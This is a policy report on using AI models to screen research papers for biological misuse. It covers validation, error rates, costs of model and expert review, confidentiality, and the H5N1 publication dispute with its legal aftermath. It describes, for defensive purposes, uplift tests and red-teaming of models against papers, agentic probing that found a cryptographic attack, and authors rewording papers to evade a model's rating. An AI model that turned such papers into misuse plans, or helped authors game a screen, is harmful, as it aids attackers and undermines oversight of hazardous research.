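At least two specialists should judge each paper independently, without seeing the model's score, and a third should settle disagreements. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used a similar procedure to validate a tool that checks whether papers share their data and follow other open practices. People extracted the information from 303 articles twice by hand, and an expert resolved the differences. Hazard is much vaguer than data sharing, so the level of agreement between specialists should be published too. If their alpha is only 0.5, we can hardly expect a model to match their labels.

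The test sample should include many harmless papers on alarming subjects, because a model is likely to misjudge them. It should also include computational work and papers from outside biology. Famous disputed papers, such as the bird flu studies, make poor test cases for a model because its training data probably includes years of argument about how dangerous they are. Papers that appeared after the model was trained would be a fairer test.

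The model should read a paper's full text, including the methods, supplements and code, because an attacker would. The study of open science practices tested its models with and without the supplementary material. A misuse study could similarly test models on abstracts and on full texts to find out how much a screen based on abstracts misses.

Testers should run each paper several times, on more than one model and with different wordings of the instructions. They should report how often each paper's verdict changed, as well as its average score. They should also rerun some papers after their authors have tried to lower the rating without removing anything of substance.

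**Published error rates.** Studies should report sensitivity and specificity for whole papers, with margins of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how other measures can mislead. It gave AI reviewers papers without planted errors and had a panel decide which of their complaints were false. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about the machine-learning papers instead of 12, but the share of its complaints that were false rose from 9% to 13% because it made far fewer complaints in total. An editor needs to know how many harmless papers would receive at least one flag, and neither percentage measures that.

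The small number of hazardous papers is the hardest limit on measuring a model's reliability. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genome-writing plans, refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts the 95% upper limit on its true refusal rate for similar plans at about 1%. By the same calculation, a model that caught all of 10 hazardous papers could still be missing up to 26% of them. It would have to catch 29 out of 29 for us to be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 90%. A server that receives 10 hazardous papers a year would take about three years to supply that many.

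Researchers could speed this up by pooling cases from many journals or having specialists write realistic mock papers. The sample would then contain a much higher share of hazardous papers than real submissions do, so the model's precision would be misleadingly high. With 100 hazardous papers and 1,000 harmless ones, the model in the earlier example would have a precision of 64%, compared with 0.7% on a server's full intake. The study should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity, and use them with the best estimate of how rare hazardous papers are to calculate precision.

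The labelled papers would also need protection, because a list of those that experts consider most dangerous would help an attacker. Wintermute and colleagues released two of their 107 tasks and keep the full set under restricted access. Other researchers could apply to check the results, under an arrangement similar to the one for the Paraphrase Project's files.

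## What the tests would cost in money, time and confidentiality

A journal could have a frontier model rate a manuscript for about a dollar, but having specialists read a flagged paper would cost far more. The model's cost is easy to calculate from published prices, but estimates of the specialists' time depend on assumptions, because nobody seems to have published how long an expert takes to review a paper for misuse.

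### The price of screening and rating

Matching keywords against titles and abstracts costs almost nothing once somebody has written the list. Using people would cost more, because checking 26,000 preprints a year at three minutes each would take 1,300 hours. bioRxiv already gets similar work free from volunteer scientists called Affiliates, who check whether each manuscript is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public.

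AI companies charge for model use by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's competing model.

Suppose a paper's full text and the instructions come to 20,000 tokens, and the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and scores. One rating would then cost:

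*(20,000 × $8 + 5,000 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.36*

Rating each paper three times, as Sharma and colleagues did, brings the cost to $1.08. The table also covers a cheaper check of titles and abstracts with GPT-4.1, the model they used. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. That row assumes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and the last row assumes 100,000 and 10,000.

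| What the model reads | Three ratings of one paper | 1,180 papers left by a keyword filter | All 26,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract (GPT-4.1) | $0.03 | $35 | $780 |
| Full text (frontier model) | $1.08 | $1,270 | $28,100 |
| Full text, supplements and code (frontier model) | $3.60 | $4,250 | $93,600 |

A preprint server that could wait for results might pay half as much. OpenAI offers most of its text models at half price for batch processing, and an earlier Anthropic rate card listed the same discount. Testing every revised version of a preprint would raise the cost again.

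### The price of an uplift test

None of the human trials of AI uplift described earlier appears to have a published cost, so this estimate uses invented but plausible rates. Each participant works for ten hours at $30 an hour, and a specialist spends half an hour marking the answer at $100 an hour, for a total of $350 per participant. In a test on AI alone, each attempt uses a million input tokens and 300,000 output tokens, which cost $20 at frontier-model prices. A computer marks the result. The number of attempts comes from the earlier calculation of how many people a test needs.

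| Rise in success the test can detect | Attempts in both groups | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 160 | $3,200 | $56,000 |
| 20% to 30% | 580 | $11,600 | $203,000 |
| 20% to 24% | 3,360 | $67,200 | $1.2 million |

Having two specialists spend two weeks designing the proxy task would add $16,000, more than the AI runs in the first two rows cost. If a specialist had to mark the answers, each AI attempt would cost $70 instead of $20.

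Laboratory trials cost even more, too much for any journal to run them for individual manuscripts. If the 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had each worked 20 hours a week for eight weeks at $30 an hour, their wages alone would have come to about $730,000.

**Deep probing.** A determined attacker would let a model work on a paper for days. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives one price for work of that depth. A team of AI agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove who sent a message, and HAWK was then a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. One researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography gave occasional guidance.

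At that price, probing 270 flagged preprints would cost $27 million a year. This is only a rough guide. The agents were looking for a new attack and had access to the published literature, so the work did not measure what any one paper added. Measuring that would take repeated runs with and without the paper, and ten of each would cost $2 million per paper. The price is also for a search that succeeded, and a tester who finds nothing has to decide when to stop paying.

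Checking a model's answer may be harder than finding it. The HAWK attack runs entirely on a computer, so anyone can see that it works. But in the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. A harmful biological plan would be even harder to check, because a responsible tester could not carry it out.

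Prices have also fallen since then. Apidog, a software company, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5 costs less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5. The same number of tokens would cost less than $40,000 today, though a different model might need more tokens or fail at the task.

### The experts' time

If the flag rate in the bioRxiv study held, a model would pass about 270 preprints a year to human reviewers. The time reviewers would need depends on how thorough the review is. The middle row below assumes that two experts spend three hours each on every paper, that they disagree on a quarter of the papers, that a third expert spends three hours on each of those, and that a member of staff spends an hour on each case. All rows value time at $100 an hour, even if the reviewers are volunteers.

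| Review of each flagged paper | Hours a year | Value of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, half an hour | 135 | $13,500 |
| Two experts, with a third if they disagree | 2,090 | $209,000 |
| A committee of five, six hours each | 8,100 | $810,000 |

Even the half-hour review costs ten times as much as the full-text ratings that produced the flags. The middle review option would take more specialist time than one full-time job.

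The keyword filter saves much more in expert time than in model fees. If the model read all 26,000 papers and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, as in the earlier example, experts would have to review about 1,300 papers, which would take about 10,000 hours. Skipping the filter would cost a server about $27,000 in extra model use and $800,000 in extra expert time.

The number of papers, 270, is manageable. In 2022 bioRxiv found that about 5% of submissions did not meet its criteria for posting, which would be nearly 1,400 a year at current volumes. Some of the 270 would presumably reach bioRxiv's dual-use experts even without the tests. But while most scientists can recognise a paper that isn't biology, far fewer can judge whether a virology method would help an attacker.

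Volunteers at some servers already have too much to do. engrXiv (2025), a small engineering server, described an influx of submissions that sounded technical but proved unsound when examined. Its moderators were declining roughly half of all submissions, and it planned to look for more volunteers. In October 2026 openRxiv wrote that its own servers had not yet seen the surge in submissions that others were experiencing. If one came, the same people might have to handle both machine-written papers and misuse flags.

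### Delay for authors

Preprint servers promise to post manuscripts quickly. bioRxiv usually takes 24 to 48 hours, but can take longer over weekends and holidays, or when staff need to discuss a manuscript. Research Square, another preprint server, posts manuscripts sent directly to it within the same time, according to its *How long will it take for my preprint to be posted?*, and does its biosecurity checks in that period.

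A model rating takes minutes, so most authors would notice no change. Authors whose papers were flagged might wait two weeks for two qualified people to be found and give their opinions. The average delay across all 26,000 preprints would be three and a half hours, but it would be unevenly spread. A laboratory that works on dangerous viruses could have nearly every paper held, and many of its papers would be most useful during an outbreak. A server could at least record the submission date, so that a delayed author didn't lose credit for being first.

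An uplift test on AI alone might take another week or two, mostly to design the task. A trial with people would take months, once the tester had recruited participants and obtained ethical approval.

Journals have more time for a misuse review, since it could run alongside refereeing without delaying the decision. Some preprints already wait for a journal's quality check. Under a service called In Review, authors who submit to a participating journal can also have the manuscript posted as a preprint, but only after that check. Research Square's *After opting in to In Review, how long will it take* puts the wait at up to three weeks, depending on the journal. Authors have accepted that delay for the sake of convenience, but may be less patient with one caused by suspicion of their work.

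### Sending an unpublished paper to an AI company

Most of the models a tester would want to use run on their developers' computers, so testing a manuscript means sending it outside the journal. The manuscript may contain results that a competitor could use, an invention the authors have not yet patented, or details about patients.

By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent guide, gives the same period for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs. Both companies offer some customers the option of having no data stored, which OpenAI must approve first. A misuse test consists of requests that the monitoring is meant to catch, so it is more likely than ordinary editing to be seen by a company's safety staff.

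Most manuscripts sent to a preprint server will be public within two days, which reduces the need for confidentiality. The exceptions are papers the server declines or sends back for peer review, including those it considers hazardous. openRxiv says that it uses text-analysis tools in screening and handles confidential author information under its privacy procedures, but it does not name the tools or specify whether manuscripts leave its own systems. Asking authors for consent is one way to address the problem. bioRxiv & medRxiv (2025) announced that bioRxiv authors could choose to send their preprints to an outside AI review service, but an optional arrangement would not suit a compulsory misuse test.

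Several funders and publishers restricted the use of AI in peer review in 2023. NIH prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, and the US National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. Elsevier and Springer Nature asked referees not to put manuscripts into such tools. These policies change often, so an editor would need to check the current wording. The restrictions were aimed at individual reviewers. A publisher can still run AI on submissions under its own contract with a supplier, as MDPI does for its ethics checks, although authors might reasonably expect to be told.

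### Records of how to misuse a paper

A successful uplift test or red-teaming exercise produces a worked example of how to misuse the manuscript, which is more dangerous than the manuscript itself. The HAWK project produced a working attack with demonstration code. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July, which was reasonable because nobody was using the scheme yet. It also published part of the model's reasoning from the AES work. The company acknowledged that researchers still need to decide what to do when a model breaks a system that people rely on. If a model turned a virology paper into a workable plan, the tester would have no designer to notify and could not safely publish any of the results.

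The tester could delete the model's answers and keep only the scores. That removes the hazard, but it leaves authors no evidence to challenge. Nobody could tell whether the model succeeded or a grader made a mistake. Keeping the full record requires secure storage, rules on who may open it, and somebody to run the system for years. The AI company may also keep a copy for its retention period. A database of model ratings would need similar protection.

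*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* says that safeguards in publishing generally move work, errors and confidentiality risks from one group to another. Wang and colleagues argue that a good safeguard has to account for who ends up with them.

A journal can avoid sending manuscripts elsewhere by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The open-weight model in the bioRxiv study gave papers much lower scores than GPT-4.1 did, so a journal would need enough expert-labelled papers to set a suitable cut-off. A weaker local model would be a poor substitute for a stronger one in an uplift test.

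Anthropic's verification programmes for scientists would reduce refusals, but they don't by themselves keep the manuscript private. The company is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will run Anthropic's automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Combined with verified access, it would probably best suit a large publisher or a national testing body, because a journal with two part-time editors is unlikely to have the infrastructure.

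### Who would pay

Preprint servers generally charge authors nothing and depend on donors. In Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Impact Story*, the people behind bioRxiv and medRxiv say that their costs rise with the number of preprints and that they want more funders to share those costs. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, their main backer, gave openRxiv $16 million, according to thenote.app. Compared with that grant, $209,000 a year for mid-level expert review looks affordable, at about $8 per preprint. Deep probing of 160 papers at the HAWK price would use up the whole grant.

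engrXiv asks member institutions for $500 a year, which would pay for frontier-model ratings of about 460 papers. A single uplift test on AI alone would cost $11,600, or about 23 memberships, not including the work of designing the task.

A small journal would struggle with the fixed costs. If it published 300 life-science papers a year and about 1% of them needed expert review, as at bioRxiv, it would have three cases and about 23 hours of work a year. It would still need a written procedure, a suitable AI contract, secure storage and a pathogen expert it could consult. It makes more sense for journals to share these than for each to arrange its own.

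If authors had to pay for the tests, those in poorer countries would struggle most. AI companies' prices don't fall with local salaries, so a test that an American laboratory can easily afford could use up much of a grant elsewhere. Some governments may also object to sending unpublished research abroad. OpenAI charges 10% extra to process data within a chosen region, where it offers that option. Verification programmes may also be slower to recognise a little-known university.

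Research funders are probably the best source of money. An $11,600 test would be 0.6% of a $2 million grant, and a funder could limit testing to the few projects experts had already identified as risky. AI companies might also donate model use, which would cost them little. But the tests could show that a donor's own model helps attackers, so a testing body would be wise to pay for at least some of its access and to use more than one company's models.

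## Who decides, and the risk of arbitrary censorship

Whoever pays for misuse tests may also want a say in what happens to the papers that fail them. Critics fear that these decisions would be arbitrary, meaning that similar papers would be treated differently, under criteria that authors cannot see, with no reasons given and no chance to appeal. A journal could answer this criticism by publishing its rule and applying it to everyone, even if the rule was harsh. Rejecting a paper on a hunch would be arbitrary even if the paper was in fact dangerous.

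Who refuses a paper also matters. If an editor declines it, the authors can send it elsewhere or post it on their own website. A government order can cover every outlet in the country, and someone who ignores it may go to prison. Official advice, grant conditions and agreements among publishers fall in between. If all the large preprint servers turned away whatever one of them had flagged, as Smith and Sandbrink have proposed for papers awaiting peer review, authors would face something close to a temporary ban that they could not challenge in court.

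### The H5N1 decision and its reversal

The dispute over Ron Fouchier's and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's bird flu papers is the best-documented case of experts advising against full publication and then changing their minds. Two accounts of how the review began differ, though both may be true. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, writes that the editors of *Science* sent Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which had funded the work, and that NIH passed it to the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, in October 2011. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, traces the review to White House security staff, who saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department.

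Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to stop or change the papers. Its members spent hundreds of hours on them in closed meetings and voted unanimously for redaction in December 2011. They thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The health department agreed.

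This advice depended on an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials had led members to believe that people with a real need could still receive the full details. The editor of *Science* wanted the same assurance before he would withhold anything. Officials spent the winter trying to set up a system and failed. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the details, since one laboratory was Dutch and the journals had readers everywhere.

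The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out how the two sides saw Fouchier's paper:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it soon? | No. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly harmful and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes. They appeared to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the original strain. |
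| Would it help health agencies? | Perhaps. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. | Not soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and surveillance was too slow to catch them. |

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, after a further delay in the Netherlands.

### What changed the experts' minds

The change came partly from revisions to the papers that clarified their results. The majority concluded that the revised text would not let someone cause harm in the near future. The board had also seen unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field and heard a classified security briefing. Kawaoka thought the members had come to better understand the work's public health value. He told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his group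 had explained how few mutations a key protein in the circulating viruses would need.

The loss of the third option, sharing the details with only some people, also mattered a great deal. By March, Imperiale said, officials had told the board that this would be impossible. Members therefore had to compare full publication with no publication, whereas in December they had compared it with a controlled release. They also worried that redaction would look like the United States keeping useful results from the countries where the virus was circulating, which supply the samples that flu surveillance depends on.

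An AI misuse test in December could have helped with only one of these matters, what a reader could do with the paper. It could not have measured the mutations' value to surveillance teams or created a lawful way to share the methods. Even testing for misuse would have been difficult. Before judging whether a model's answer was a success, the testers would have had to settle whether the viruses in Fouchier's manuscript were both harmful and airborne, and 18 well-informed people could not agree on that.

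Michael Osterholm, a dissenter who voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, wrote in a six-page letter that NIH officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that would produce the result they got, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. NIH's Amy Patterson denied this. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports her reply that he had misunderstood the meeting's purpose, which was to assess the revised manuscripts, not to reconsider the old ones. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because the session was closed. Ehrlich recalls that the secrecy led to leaks, false assumptions and reporting errors that members could not correct without breaking confidentiality.

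### The Dutch export licence

The American board could only advise, but the Dutch government could use a 2009 EU regulation that required a licence to send certain dual-use goods and technology outside the EU. The regulation covered highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and technical information about them, so emailing a manuscript to a journal in Washington could count as an export. Enemark writes that no European government had applied the rule to a scientific manuscript before.

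In April 2012 the ministry told Fouchier that he needed a licence. The maximum penalty for deliberately exporting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier told NPR that *Science* would have a constitutional right to publish once he formally submitted the paper, and that the Dutch government wanted to use export control to prevent this. He believed his work was exempt but applied under protest.

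In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012), the state secretary responsible, told parliament on 27 April that he had granted the licence. The only consideration he gave was the NSABB's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it. Advice that was not binding in the United States thus helped to shape a legally binding decision in the Netherlands. A model's misuse score could gain similar influence if officials began to rely on it, whatever its designers intended.

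Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Centre, went to court to challenge the licence requirement. His side relied on two exemptions in the regulation, for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research. The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013:

- **Public domain.** The court found that the study went beyond known methods. It noted that the willingness of *Science* to publish the paper was itself a sign of novelty.
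- **Basic research.** The court decided that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that scientists could not settle for themselves whether their work was basic.

The first of these rulings leaves new papers with little protection. Journals want new results, and by its reasoning a result new enough to publish is not yet in the public domain.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in mid-2015 without deciding whether the research was exempt. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage for a court to remedy. In October the health minister told parliament that the ruling left the export control system intact and that researchers had to check before publication whether they needed a licence, according to Ziengs and Schippers (2015), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*.

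Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on Dutch biosecurity policy, described the remaining uncertainty in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). A scientist who objected to the requirement could usefully challenge it in court only before applying for a licence. It was unclear how the rule applied to a European journal with readers abroad, or to a talk at a foreign conference. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had wanted a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage. The government refused in 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy regretted this, partly because both offices belonged to the government, and told Erasmus Magazine that there was "the same uncertainty as before."

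### Legal limits on government control

American law makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance, a practice called prior restraint. The Supreme Court has presumed prior restraints unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

The closest case to a hazardous scientific paper came in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The article drew mainly on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. A judge might also stop a paper that clearly explained how to start a pandemic, but officials would have to learn of the paper and go to court before it circulated. An AI model's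 rating would be weak evidence for such an order.

Courts can also limit the conditions the government attaches to funding. In 1991 a federal court struck down a clause in an NIH research contract that required Stanford University to seek approval before publishing preliminary results. The judge objected partly because the grounds on which officials could refuse were vague. An agency that required its grant holders to pass a misuse test before publishing might face a similar challenge.

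Export control is the main complication. US rules normally exempt the results of basic research, but only while scientists share them openly. Alice Gast, who co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, told NPR that the exemption no longer applies once researchers agree to limit access. The bird flu researchers lost the exemption this way when they reluctantly accepted the board's first recommendation. The international experts invited to the March meeting could read the revised papers only under special licences, on paper copies they had to return. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, on the horsepox study, adds that a scientist may need a licence even to discuss such unpublished work with someone outside the United States.

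A journal that restricted a flagged methods section could therefore create a legal problem for authors with foreign colleagues, if the information was on a control list. Full publication would avoid the problem, so authors have a reason to resist restriction, even though editors might consider it a mild compromise. In 2012 the NSABB urged the US government to develop a secure way of sharing sensitive findings quickly. The IBBIS scheme for the Paraphrase Project's files, which came thirteen years later, is a private system of this kind.

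The EU replaced its 2009 regulation in 2021 but kept the exemptions for basic research and the public domain. Member states decide on licences, and some also take advice. In Germany, the main research funder and the national academy set up a joint committee in 2014 to make recommendations on security-relevant research and help universities follow them, according to *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research*.

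Enemark thinks governments need an option between refusal and full publication. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", under which authors would send the complete findings to named recipients. A journal editor could confirm by letter that referees had approved the science. The government would pay the costs and also pass the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse it of hiding weapons research. Sharing the findings this widely is hard to accept, because it would give the methods to any member government with a secret weapons programme.

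### When encouragement becomes pressure

The US Constitution restrains the government but not private journals, so officials might be tempted to have journals suppress papers that the government cannot. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated similar pressure on book distributors as censorship. A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books had sent them lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the justices held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it.

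By that standard, a government could probably publish a free testing tool or pay a preprint server's testing costs. Its position would be much weaker if it hinted that journals publishing flagged papers would lose federal business. A national institute that ran tests for journals would fall between these cases. Much would depend on whether officials wrote the criteria, whether they saw the results for individual papers, and whether a journal could ignore a result without being penalized.

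Authors can also come under pressure. The July 2026 US policy only makes suggestions to journals, but its funding penalties apply to researchers and institutions. An author who fears a penalty may agree to any cut an editor suggests, or never submit the paper.

### Vague rules and the suspended projects

Critics of the 2026 policy have focused on its wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science*, as quoted by SEJ, that it could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to chill research on infectious disease in general. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results.

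According to the same *Science* report, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), NIH suspended 40 existing projects in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so experts don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not work directly with a pathogen. NIH later suspended at least a few more.

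The suspensions stopped federal money for experiments but did not forbid anyone to publish a result, so they cannot show that a journal using an AI test would refuse tuberculosis papers. The published details also do not show that all 40 decisions were wrong. For example, some tuberculosis experiments could make the bacterium resistant to treatment, which is one of the policy's seven outcomes.

The case does support the narrower conclusion that a broad definition can cover a lot of work its supporters were not worried about, especially when officials act before explaining the definition. In May 2025, NIH told grant holders to look for possible dangerous gain-of-function research in their own projects and to comply with guidance that did not yet exist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*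 (2025). A journal that began testing papers for misuse before setting a threshold would put authors in a similar position.

There is also some evidence that scientists avoid reviews they fear. Under the 2017 US rules, a committee that kept its members and deliberations secret reviewed certain experiments before the government would fund them. By 2023 it had vetted only three projects, partly because some scientists had shelved proposals that might trigger a long review, according to a report carried by the NZ Herald. If papers had to be tested before publication, some would go unwritten for the same reason. Nobody can count those papers, so a journal's refusal rate would understate the test's effect.

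Trust in the people applying a rule also matters. When President Trump signed the executive order behind the policy in 2025, Lipsitch said he would have been "95% supportive" if an earlier administration had written it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He liked many of its aims but worried about how the Trump administration would carry them out. Similarly, even if one government runs a misuse test with restraint, a later one could use it to discourage a whole field.

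### What a model adds to the problem

An AI model can treat similar papers differently because its verdicts vary between runs. If a model flags a given paper with probability *p* each time it reads it, the chance that two identical papers get different verdicts is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Taking the majority verdict of three runs reduces this chance for clear cases but does nothing for the closest ones:

| Chance of a flag in one run | Different verdicts, one run each | Different verdicts, majority of three |
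|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 30% | 42% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

These figures assume the runs are independent. Updating the model can change *p*, so two similar papers submitted a month apart might effectively face different rules.

The model's developer, a private company, also sets some of the criteria. The journal writes the instructions, but the developer decides what the model is trained to treat as dangerous and which requests its filters block. It may change either without telling journals. Authors cannot ask the company for its reasons, and neither can most editors. If the government pressured the developer, the effect could reach hundreds of journals that had never received an official request.

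A model that reacts to the names of listed pathogens would put most of the burden on the people who study them, including those who work on vaccines and diagnostic tests. At the bioRxiv study's flag rate of 23.2%, a laboratory posting five papers a year that matched the keyword filter would have about a 73% chance of at least one flag, if the flags were independent. A laboratory whose papers never matched the filter would have no flags, and young scientists might reasonably choose to work there instead.

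Supporters of testing can reply that people are inconsistent too. The NSABB reversed a unanimous vote in just over three months. In between, experts meeting at the World Health Organization disagreed with the board, and a third of the board still disagreed in March. No one can rerun the March meeting with another agenda to find out whether Osterholm was right. With a model, an auditor can repeat the review a thousand times, change the name of the virus or the authors' country, and count how often the verdict changes. A journal can also publish the rubric and the instructions.

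This advantage depends on auditors having access to the same version of the model, and companies retire old versions. A published rubric doesn't show how the model weighs each part, so auditors have to test the model's verdicts as well as read the rubric. Open-weight models are easier to keep and examine, but less useful for finding out what the strongest model could do.

Inconsistency between human editors also has a benefit, because authors whose paper one editor misjudges can try another, as the horsepox authors did. If every journal used the same model, all of them could misjudge the same harmless paper. A shared model would make it harder for a dangerous paper to find a lenient journal, but it would also take away an unfairly treated author's second chance, which makes the other safeguards more important.

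### Which safeguards would help

A narrow rule would probably do the most good. In 2012 the NSABB supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. A journal could adopt much the same standard for refusing a paper. The 2012 US policy was also narrow, covering only research that involved both one of 15 listed agents and one of seven listed effects. The bioRxiv rubric, by contrast, flagged a paper for a high score on any one of 17 criteria. But a narrow rule will miss some new kinds of hazard.

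Public criteria let authors predict a decision and argue with it. In 2013 the US health department published seven conditions that certain bird flu projects had to meet before it would fund them. One was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, and another was that no safer method could answer the question. Publishing conditions that general gives an attacker almost no help. A journal could likewise publish its threshold and name the model it uses while keeping the proxy tasks private. Some authors would still reword their papers to score better.

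Leaving the decision to a person helps only if that person feels free to overrule the model. An expert who sees a score of 5 before reading the paper may look for reasons to agree with it, so journals could ask experts to record an opinion before they see the score. The choice of experts also matters. Ehrlich objected that an agency that has paid for research has a stake in seeing it published. She proposed a presidential commission that editors could consult, with its own staff and budget, access to security information, and limits on the funder's part in discussions. The review body under the 2026 policy has some of this independence, but it judges funding proposals and has no role in publication.

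The NSABB's findings of March 2012 are a good example of how to give written reasons. In six pages, the board explained the majority's view, gave the minority's objections and described what sort of detail the paper should leave out, without revealing a method. The Dutch decision was much less informative, and Enemark could not establish how the government had weighed the benefits and risks. A journal could give authors the full reasons in confidence and publish a shorter version. Reasons such as "the model scored this paper 4" would not be enough, because authors cannot respond to a score without knowing what it is based on.

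An appeal needs to be heard before the decision takes effect, by people who did not make the decision. The Dutch litigation took three years and ended without settling whether the law applied, and the paper had long been public by then. openRxiv already lets authors challenge a refusal. For a misuse flag, the appeal reviewers would need the manuscript, the test record and an expert in the authors' field, and such experts are scarce. Running the paper through a second model as an extra check would take little effort, but two models can share a bias.

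Temporary restrictions tend to outlast their purpose, so time limits deserve more attention than they usually get. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause some experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The projects that NIH suspended in 2025 were still on hold more than a year later. A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when it passes, and for most flagged papers the sensible rule is to publish. Automatic publication would be reckless for the few papers that experts consider extremely dangerous, so a named person could extend the delay once and explain why in writing. The limits would have to be much shorter during an outbreak.

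Published error figures would let outsiders check whether the other safeguards work. A server could report each year how many papers it flagged, delayed, refused and cleared on appeal, broken down by field, without identifying any of them. US government reporting has been poor. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the health department reported on risky pathogen projects to other federal bodies but not more widely. Totals would not reveal mistakes, so independent experts would also need to re-examine a random sample of flagged and passed papers. Most journals would have too few serious cases to calculate a meaningful error rate and would have to pool their figures. Even then, the figures would be better for identifying false alarms than for confirming that a refusal was right, because nobody can observe the harm that a withheld paper would have caused.
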